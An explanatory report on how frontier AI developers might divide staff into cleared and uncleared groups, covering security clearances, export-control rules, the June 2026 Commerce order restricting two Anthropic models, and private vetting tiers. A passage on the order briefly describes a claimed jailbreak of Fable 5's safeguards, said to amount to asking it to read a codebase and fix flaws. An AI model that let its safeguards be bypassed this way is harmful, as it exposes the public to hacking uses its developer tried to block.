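# Splitting a frontier AI developer into cleared and uncleared workforces

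## What splitting the workforce means and who can be cleared

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains some of the most capable AI models. When a developer splits its workforce, it reserves its most sensitive work for staff who pass a test set by the company or the government. The restricted side is the staff who pass, and the general side is everyone else at the company.

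Two engineers at one such developer, Ruth and Daniel, might both work on making training runs cheaper, but only Ruth is on the restricted side. Ruth's account gives her access to the training code for the company's next model, and she can test that model months before any customer sees it. Her badge opens a room where staff leave their phones at the door. Daniel can't enter that room or find anything about the project in the company's internal documents, and he runs his experiments on a model already on sale. If he asks over lunch how Ruth's team cut the cost of its last run, she can't tell him, even if the answer would save him a month of work.

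Ruth and Daniel are invented, and internal access at OpenAI, at least, has been much less restricted than in their example. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, The Indian Express cited five people familiar with the matter who described years of internal complaints. They said anyone who could access the company's code could also see the technical details underlying many of its projects. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. One of the newspaper's sources said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August.

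### What a developer has to protect

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. A researcher can memorize one and leave with it, so controls on files protect these secrets only partly. Unreleased models are a separate problem from their weights, because an employee can query a model through an internal tool without having the weights file. Classified customer work consists of the government's data and whatever the developer builds around it.

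For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which security measures matter most. Hardware enclaves, which protect weights, code and data while a computer is using them, ranked fourth. Enclaves don't protect conversations, though. The Indian Express reported that in October 2026 federal agents arrested a Saudi national, then an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the court filing, he also used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

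Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from US intelligence agencies. Adding a former intelligence officer to the security team doesn't split a company's workforce, however. A split begins when the company decides which of its own engineers may see what, and it needs a test to make that decision.

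### How the government clears a company and a person

The best-known official test is the security clearance, a US government decision that a person may receive classified information. It is normally open only to US citizens. Classified information, under the definitions in eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, is information that the government has determined to need protection from disclosure in the interest of national security, and has designated accordingly. (eCFR is the government's continuously updated online version of federal regulations.) There are three levels, which follow the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak:

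- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide that Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at RAND wrote for the government, describes sensitive compartmented information (SCI) as a designation that lets holders of a Top Secret clearance into particular compartments of intelligence. A compartment is a body of information open only to named people who need it for their work. SCI is therefore not a fourth clearance level above Top Secret, though people often speak of it as one.

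Before any employee of a private company can see classified material, the company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out the conditions. It is part of a rule known to contractors as the NISPOM (the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual). A government contracting office or a contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor the company, which cannot apply for itself, and the sponsor must identify a legitimate government need. The company must exist under US law and be located in the United States. The senior manager with authority over the facility, the facility security officer and the official in charge of detecting insider threats must each hold a clearance. The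 government also examines foreign ownership, control or influence, which could matter to a developer that has raised money abroad. A cleared company still needs separate government approval of its storage arrangements before it may keep classified material on its premises.

Before an engineer can be cleared, her employer must determine that access is essential to work on a classified contract (eCFR, § 117.10 of the same rule). She then fills in a long questionnaire about her life and usually gives fingerprints. After some database checks, the agency may grant an interim clearance. An investigator verifies her answers, pulls records and, for more sensitive positions, may interview her and people who know her. A government adjudicator then decides the case under national guidelines. Walsh and colleagues stress that a person cannot start this process alone and that agencies differ. Some require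 a polygraph, and one agency may accept a risk that another would not. After the clearance is granted, automated checks continue to cover such things as foreign travel, credit, criminal activity and suspicious finances, and the holder submits a new questionnaire every five years. Waiting for a decision can disrupt the employer's hiring plans.

A clearance only makes Ruth eligible for classified information up to a certain level. To see a given document, she must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. The rule defines need-to-know as a determination, by someone who already lawfully holds the information, that she requires it for tasks essential to a classified contract or program. Two engineers with identical clearances may therefore be unable to discuss their work with each other. If a developer adopted clearances without need-to-know, everyone on its restricted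 side could read everything held there.

The rule leaves a narrow opening for non-citizens, the limited access authorization. The government may grant one in "rare circumstances", where a person has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. It excludes Top Secret material, intelligence information, communications-security information and anything the government has not approved for release to the person's own country. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, adds the practical terms. The authorization covers one program or project and lapses when that work ends. The employer must first obtain a disclosure decision or an export licence. It must also have an approved technology control plan, meaning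 written rules on who may reach controlled technology and how the company screens, limits and logs access. The candidate undergoes an investigation as deep as the one normally required for Top Secret, but receives access only up to Secret. The authorization could work for one foreign specialist on one government project, but not for a developer that wants to keep a team of foreign researchers on its next model.

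### US persons, foreign persons and deemed exports

Export-control law classifies people by legal status alone. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military technology, define a US person as a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", which covers citizens, refugees and people with asylum (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Organisations incorporated to do business in the United States also count as US persons. Anyone else is a foreign person, as are foreign companies and governments.

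Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on civilian and dual-use technology, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, even if that person is the company's own employee. This is called a deemed export. *§ 734.13 Export*, from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR, treats the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from India later became a Canadian citizen, showing her controlled source code in a San Francisco office would be an export to Canada. The definition leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and doesn't mention model weights, so a developer has to work out which of its files count as "technology" or "source code".

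A deemed export can be legal even without a licence. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* note that the technology may not require one or may qualify for an exception. The deemed export rules do not apply to citizens or permanent residents, or to refugees and asylum holders who meet the statute's terms.

An employer can establish that someone is a US person from documents, without an investigation. The person's status would be the same if they were deep in debt or paid by a foreign intelligence service. Nor does being a foreign person imply that anyone has found a reason for suspicion. US-person status determines whether the law treats a disclosure to someone as an export, but it was not designed to measure trustworthiness.

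The two systems also define "foreign" differently. Under the clearance rule, a foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen or national, so a green-card holder is a foreign national for access to classified information despite being a US person under export controls. The clearance rule also has its own definition of "U.S. person", which includes permanent residents but omits refugees and asylees. A company that writes "US persons only" into a policy should name the regulation it means.

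| Employee's status | Controlled technology under the EAR | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No deemed export | Can hold a clearance, after sponsorship, investigation and adjudication |
| Permanent resident, or refugee or asylee who meets the statute's terms | No deemed export | No clearance; limited access authorization in rare cases |
| Other foreign national, such as an engineer on a work visa | Deemed export, which may need a licence | No clearance; limited access authorization in rare cases |

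### Why a powerful model is not classified

A developer cannot get clearances for, say, the 200 people working on its next commercial model if their work involves no classified information, and a model does not become classified merely because it is powerful. This is true even if the developer concludes that clearances are the better test because they at least involve looking into a person's life.

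Section 117.13 of the clearance rule, in eCFR, limits what can be classified. Only a government official with written authority can make the initial decision to classify information. The information must be at least partly owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. Material that a contractor originates outside a classified contract must also incorporate classified information to which the contractor already had access. A model that a company trains at its own expense, on data it gathered itself, for sale to the public, meets neither condition, however dangerous it might be in the wrong hands.

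A contractor that believes its own research should be classified can ask an interested agency to decide. It sends the agency the material, marked as awaiting a decision, and protects it as though it were classified in the meantime. The agency's decision is still subject to the conditions on ownership and origin.

A developer that holds a classified contract must still limit its clearance requests to the minimum number of people the work requires, and the rule expressly forbids using requests to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A developer with 30 people on a defense project can seek clearances for those 30, but not for the hundreds who train the underlying model, because they don't work on the contract.

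The law treats nuclear technology differently. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Department of Energy may classify information about the design of atomic weapons or the production of special nuclear material because of its subject matter alone, even if it was privately generated. The NISPOM has no equivalent provision for AI. Without a new statute, the most direct route to classifying a model would be through a contract. A model that the government commissioned, or that a developer trained on classified data, could plausibly meet the conditions for classification. A government lawyer might also argue that some order or licence had put a commercial model "under the control of" the United States. It is unclear how broadly those words apply, and a developer would be unwise to plan its staffing around them.

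### A cleared government team and a split through core research

The gap explains why one form of split already exists while another has mostly only been discussed. A developer with government customers can run a cleared team for them because the classified contract creates the need for clearance that the rule requires.

Judging by its job advertisements, OpenAI has such a team. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* is an advertisement for someone to manage the clearances, briefings and debriefings of employees who support classified government work. The specialist will handle "a high-volume operational queue" and must already hold Top Secret eligibility and current SCI access. A second advertisement, OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, is for a security officer to help build secure facilities in San Francisco and Washington and get them accredited by the government. The standards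 it lists include the NISPOM and ICD 705, the intelligence community's directive on SCIFs, which are rooms or buildings accredited for handling certain classified intelligence. Job advertisements are a reasonable place to look for evidence because the NISPOM bars a contractor from using its facility clearance for promotion but allows it to advertise positions that require a personal clearance.

Neither advertisement shows that OpenAI has divided the people who build its models. The security officer's duties do include "sensitive R&D initiatives", which might mean research beyond the government programs or only research done for them. On the plainer reading, the cleared team takes models the general side has built and uses them in its work for government customers. Ruth's counterpart on that team would know a great deal about an agency's data and possibly nothing about how the next model is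 trained.

Splitting core model development would be more awkward, because it would divide colleagues who write the same training code and read each other's results. This kind of split is mostly a proposal. Gekker and colleagues include vetting "adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities" among the mechanisms that government and industry still need to build, but they do not rank it among their ten most important priorities. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue for vetting by individual risk so that American developers can keep recruiting abroad. A company could set up private vetting tiers of that kind without waiting for a classified contract.

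The companies may not want to split their workforces. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and dividing a research group would slow its work somewhat. But the companies may not get to decide, since an order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

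## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No other frontier developer is known to have received an order that divided its staff by nationality. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later. Most of the argument during that time was about customers, and Anthropic's foreign staff were involved largely because of how export law defines an export.

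### From launch to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Fable 5 was for general users, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a limited group. Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities, and it launched Fable 5 on June 9, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

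Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say that users could get around the models' safeguards (jailbreak them). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described the call and the bad feeling that followed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Executives had less than 90 minutes to take the models down, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. Anthropic could not identify its foreign users that quickly, so it switched both models off for every customer that night. Its older models stayed available.

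Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The letter also removed the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls, including those on deemed exports (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). For those four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public.

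### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials gave several reasons for the order, none of them about Anthropic's staff. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but didn't explain how. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that another company's claimed jailbreak had prompted the action. The official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until federal agencies had strengthened their own defences. According to the White House, officials had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the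 company had revoked that access without needing the threat.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was minor. The technique, it said, amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, and no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. It doubted that any company could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and said that recalling models over narrow failures would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set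 out in statute.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the company had declined to fix the flaw or pull the model, while the source close to Anthropic told Axios it had not refused. When Commerce relented two weeks later, it was still unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

Even on the government's account, it is hard to see how barring foreign employees would have addressed a jailbreak. A jailbreak helps someone who has only the safeguarded model, and employees with access to Mythos 5 already had the version with fewer safeguards. A staff restriction makes more sense as protection against theft. *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, connected the order with growing concern in Washington about stolen model weights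 and insiders. The reporters gave this as background, however, and officials did not include it among their reasons for the order.

### How a licence letter reached employees in San Francisco

The government issued the order through an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a way for BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period a new regulation normally requires. The government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

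Lutnick relied on two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a provision of the Export Administration Regulations on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The firm found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

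The letter applied to employees inside the United States because it expressly covered deemed exports. Anthropic needs a licence to let an engineer on a work visa use Mythos 5 in San Francisco if that counts as releasing controlled technology to her.

It is doubtful that using a model counts as a release, because the user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on large numbers of its answers. The Harvard Law Review considers this argument weak, because the deemed export rule excludes object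 code even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the model weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, since they are the technology itself. The legal case was therefore strongest against the small group of Anthropic researchers who handle the weights, and weakest against the foreign customers the government was worried about.

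Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order before any court had settled the question.

### "Foreign person" and "foreign national"

Accounts of the order differ on whom it covered, which matters most to permanent residents. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its report. Lutnick required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He put "foreign person" in quotation marks, as if it were a defined term, and the EAR's definition excludes citizens and permanent residents. Axios also wrote of foreign persons, as did Khawam and Schnabel.

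Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national", including Anthropic employees. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) took this to mean the company's non-citizen staff, and a Semafor report described access as limited to "US nationals". Under either reading, a researcher who has held a green card for ten years would lose access.

The table compares the two versions, assuming that use of a model counts as an export and that Anthropic has no licence.

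| Employee | Lutnick's wording: any foreign person, or any destination abroad | "Foreign national", read as any non-citizen |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in San Francisco | Keeps access | Keeps access |
| Permanent resident in San Francisco | Keeps access | Loses access |
| Refugee or asylee who meets the statute's terms, in San Francisco | Keeps access | Loses access |
| Engineer on a work visa in San Francisco | Loses access | Loses access |
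| US citizen working from London | Loses access | Keeps access |

Lutnick's licence requirement covered every destination as well as every foreign person, so an American employee could lose access by working abroad.

The letter's wording bound Anthropic, so green-card holders in the United States were probably never barred. But officials may not have been careful about the terms. Lutnick's June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's "foreign national employees", apparently meaning the people he had called foreign persons two weeks earlier. With 90 minutes to comply and criminal penalties for a mistake, a company might reasonably cut off every non-citizen first and check for green cards later. Anthropic has not said publicly whom it cut off.

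### The effect inside the company

Khawam and Schnabel write that Anthropic stopped its foreign-person employees from using both models. The restriction lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5, going by the dates of Lutnick's letters. The dates when individual employees regained access are not public.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever worked as two groups. The company said it was removing access "for all users", which may or may not have included its American staff. If it did, the whole company went without the models for two weeks and never had to run a split. If American staff kept access, Mythos 5 must have been available to only some members of some teams, but no employee has publicly described working that way.

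The staff messages that became public mostly show confusion. According to the Times reporting relayed by NDTV, managers' explanations changed several times. Some workers were told that foreign companies might gain access to the models, while others heard about a serious security vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee asked. Nearly a week after the order, many still didn't know the reason for it. The messages mention clients and the company's future, but not a delayed experiment or a cancelled training run. On the third day, Rozenshtein warned that the order might keep out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the very flaw that worried the government. His prediction was plausible, but there is no public evidence on whether it came true.

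The number of people affected is also unknown. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* that the government approved H-1B visas, a common work visa for specialists, for 219 people at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That figure excludes staff abroad and those on other visas, and it may include people who have since left or become permanent residents. By a broader estimate, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, but using that share would greatly overstate the number affected because many of those researchers are citizens or hold green cards.

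### Whether such a rule would make frontier development unworkable

A few hours after the letter arrived, Albergotti (2026) wrote in Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that other developers would face the same restrictions if the directive was real policy and not retribution against Anthropic. He expected that frontier models would then be unprofitable to build and "potentially even illegal" to develop, because so many foreigners work on them at every major company.

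His point about profit depends on which customers a developer can sell to. Anthropic lost all its sales of the two models because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. A developer that had verified its customers' status in advance could have kept selling to US persons, though it would still have lost its sales to everyone else.

The claim about illegality is weaker, because Lutnick required a licence and did not forbid the work. But a licence would not have solved the problem quickly. Khawam and Schnabel explain that an ordinary deemed export application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. A developer with 200 affected researchers would file 200 applications and run its project without those researchers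 while it waited. If BIS refused most of the applications or took a year to decide, Albergotti would be close to right in practice.

Preparation would help more with staff than with customers. An employer can record in advance each employee's legal status, which models they use and whether they can access the weights. With those records, Anthropic could have shut out only the people the order covered and kept everyone else working. It would still have lost their work on the two models while the order lasted, and an access system cannot replace a specialist's expertise. The order named only two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so foreign researchers could continue on other projects, including a successor, as long as the work did not involve either model.

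An exemption solves the staffing problem, and Commerce granted one after two weeks. The June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lets all of Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without individual applications, even though Commerce still kept the model from most foreign customers. Officials were evidently willing to treat a developer's staff differently from its users once they had time to consider it. Albergotti's argument therefore holds only for a lasting rule that covered every developer and came with neither an exemption nor workable licences. The June order lacked an exemption for its first two weeks but met none of the other conditions.

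Commerce could still send another such letter at short notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). In his June 26 letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

The administration may have considered something closer to what Albergotti feared. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report by The Information that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US developers from frontier models. Industry objections reportedly kept the idea out of the president's June 2 executive order on AI. It is unclear from this second-hand account how far the proposal got or whether it would have exempted permanent residents, but it would have applied across the industry and targeted employees from the start.

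## Choosing the test for admission

Unless the government imposes a rule, a developer can choose how to admit people to its restricted side. It can rely on government clearances, on US-person status, or on its own vetting, with deeper checks for people with more sensitive access. It can also combine these methods, such as clearances for a Pentagon contract and its own vetting for the team that trains the next model.

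| | Government clearance | US-person status | Private vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government adjudicator | The law defines the status, and the company checks documents | The company |
| What they check | The person's life, finances and foreign ties | Citizenship, permanent residence, refugee or asylee status | Whatever the company may lawfully ask and find out |
| Who is excluded | Non-citizens, with rare exceptions; citizens who fail; anyone without classified work to do | Everyone on a temporary visa, however trustworthy | People whose checks raise concerns the company won't accept |
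| What the company can do after a "no" | Give the person unclassified work | Apply for an export licence, or keep the person off controlled work | Refuse, grant narrower access, add supervision or reconsider |

The power to reconsider is useful, but it also exposes private vetting to pressure from managers. Suppose Ruth's manager wants to hire a brilliant researcher who can't explain some income from abroad. He has no say in the result if the job needs a clearance, but if the company does its own vetting, he can press the security team to approve the researcher. A developer that vets its own staff should give the decision to someone who doesn't report to the research managers.

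A US-person rule can be a legal requirement or company policy. A company can waive its own policy, but a nationality policy that no law requires may break discrimination law.

### How many people each test leaves

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 500 are US citizens, 200 are permanent residents or other US persons, and 300 hold temporary visas. Its core training team of 50 is more international, with 15 citizens, 10 other US persons and 25 people on temporary visas.

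| Test | Eligible in the whole company | Eligible in the training team |
|---|---|---|
| Government clearance | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| US-person status | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Private vetting | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

A US-person rule would leave 25 of the 50 people on the training team, whereas the company-wide average would predict 35. Whether the team could still function also depends on which people remain. If the only two who understand the data pipeline are on visas, the 25 left may not be able to train anything.

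All these numbers are upper limits. The clearance figure drops to zero if the work involves no classified information, because the company then has no grounds to request clearances. Under private vetting, if the company turned down one person in 20 regardless of status, 950 would pass. Export law would still apply to them, so if the work involved technology that needs a licence for every foreign person, only the 665 US persons among them could start at once.

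Real developers don't publish these figures, so Khawam and Schnabel cite data on the wider field. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The think tank MacroPolo looked at the authors of papers at top AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, for its Global AI Talent Tracker. It found that 38 percent of them had done their undergraduate degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Khawam and Schnabel add that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions, but they don't specify which researchers this counts.

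Neither measure records citizenship, so some of these researchers could hold a clearance. MacroPolo's tracker counts researchers by where they studied, and includes people working all over the world. The figures make it likely that a developer would lose many researchers under a strict nationality rule, but they don't show whether it would lose 10 percent of a team or half.

### What goes into a technology control plan

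Whichever test it picks, a developer needs rules for applying it. Companies that handle export-controlled technology write these into a technology control plan. Khawam and Schnabel list six elements that BIS looks for in such a plan, and argue that AI developers can adapt them. At an AI developer they might work as follows:

- Management commitment: a senior executive signs the plan and gives a named person the authority to refuse access, even to the head of research.
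- Physical security: badges and locked rooms keep people without approval away from controlled work and from the screens that show it.
- Information security: account permissions limit who can open the weights, the training code and the unreleased models, and the company logs their use.
- Personnel screening: the company applies its admission test before it grants access.
- Training: staff learn what they may share and with whom. If Daniel were a foreign person, Ruth would need to know that showing him controlled source code could count as an export.
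- Self-evaluation: the company regularly checks its own compliance, for instance by comparing the list of approved people with the list of working accounts.

Information security needs the most adaptation. In other industries, an access log records who opened a stored file. An unreleased AI model can produce controlled information on demand, so an engineer who tests it on weapons might receive technical data that nobody at the company wrote down. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want developers to log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. The logs would deter misuse, help the company detect violations, and give it the records it needs if it voluntarily discloses a violation to the government.

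Most employees will never need controlled information, so a good plan exempts them from deep vetting. This only works if access is already limited. People familiar with the matter told The Indian Express that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects. If so, matching checks to access would have meant deeply vetting a large share of its engineers.

### Vetting in levels

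Khawam and Schnabel propose three levels of checks. For most staff, the company would confirm legal status and compare names against government lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological, chemical or hacking abilities, would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. It would include a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks, and a judgement based on the government's clearance guidelines, which cover factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

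*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed scheme. It is a preliminary, non-binding draft of what a developer would need to reach Security Level 5, the level of protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, but their involvement doesn't mean that either company endorses it.

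Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to protected models and critical systems.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure packet and baseline checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
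| SenL-2 | Disclosure packet and somewhat deeper checks | As for SenL-1 | None beyond SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure packet and deeper checks | More intensive than SenL-2 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | As above, plus verified interviews with the person and their references | More intensive than SenL-3 | Accepting two-person approval for critical operations; giving notice of travel |
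| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure packet is modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for security clearance applicants, but the company can check the answers only against sources a private employer may lawfully use. Even SenL-1 staff, who have ordinary office access, would complete one, which is a lot to ask of them.

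The company would re-screen SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months, as well as anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose monitoring raises an alarm. Cleared government contractors submit a new questionnaire only every five years, but automated government checks run in the meantime. A private company doesn't have the same access to government databases, which may be why Thiergart and colleagues chose shorter intervals.

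The draft explicitly extends restrictions past employment only for SenL-5 staff, and Thiergart and colleagues leave the terms to a separate framework document. Those terms will matter to recruits, because a ban on joining a rival could deter a good engineer from taking the job, while a duty to keep reporting suspicious approaches for two years would be a minor nuisance.

SenL-5 might also become a much larger group than "custodians of the weights" suggests. The protected network is inside hardened areas called Red Zones, which only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. If the hypothetical training team worked on that network every day, most of its 50 members would need either SenL-5 status or a constant SenL-5 escort.

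### Whether private vetting can stop a state

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt it is strong enough and list that question among the draft's main open problems. They are planning against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A company can interview a candidate's references and search the records it has access to, but a foreign intelligence service with that budget can supply convincing references. The company also can't check classified files to see whether a candidate's old supervisor works for that service.

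Their draft partly makes up for this with dual authorization, which requires two people to approve any critical operation on a protected model. If the operation involves the weights, at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. A spy on the team would need an accomplice, or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Dual authorization protects algorithmic secrets less well, because a researcher can memorize them.

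Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need the government's help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. President Trump offered some help in June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated a week before the Anthropic order, he told the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced AI from theft and other threats. They may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and running joint security exercises, among other measures.

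Trump gave the officials 120 days, which ended on October 3, 2026. The deadline applied to the partnerships, so officials could have met it without vetting any employees. Companies don't have to take part (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Developers can't insist on help either, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

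By December 2026, no agency was publicly known to have started a vetting programme for AI developers under the memorandum. An unannounced one could exist, since Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many details of the government's new process with AI companies remained confidential. But a developer hiring now can't base its plans on an unannounced programme.

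The memorandum doesn't define vetting assistance. A year earlier, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, had described three forms it could take:

- Clearances without a contract: the government would investigate and clear researchers whose work it considers to be in the national interest. This would depart from the contractor rule, which ties clearances to classified work. It would cover only citizens, so at most 500 people at the invented company.
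- Investigation without a clearance: the government would look for ties to foreign intelligence services, for example, and share its findings with the company, which would then decide. This could cover foreign nationals, and so all 1,000 staff, but the investigating agency would need new legal authority.
- Database screening: the company would send in names, and an agency would answer pass or fail.

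A government investigation without a clearance would suit a developer best, since it would draw on what the government knows and still leave foreign researchers eligible. But it would be slow to set up. DCSA, which would do the investigations, already had a substantial backlog of clearance cases when Mitch and colleagues wrote.

Database screening would be quicker but less thorough. The government once screened people seeking access to chemical plants this way and identified at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. Such screening can catch people the government already suspects, but it would pass a researcher whom a foreign service first approaches a year after she is hired. Mitch and colleagues also warn that it can flag innocent people when records are old or incomplete.

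In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to work with DCSA to design a screening process for AI staff that balances security against hiring speed. He thinks this may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, as a precedent.

### California's limits on confidential checks

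Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act makes some background checks hard to keep secret. The Act applies when an employer uses an outside firm to produce an investigative report on someone for employment purposes. Khawam and Schnabel explain that the employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover and get written permission. The person may also request a copy of the report.

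This is reasonable for an ordinary job, but awkward when a company is checking whether a candidate works for a foreign government. If the report mentions a suspicious contact, a real agent who reads it learns what the company knows and perhaps how it found out. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law's requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

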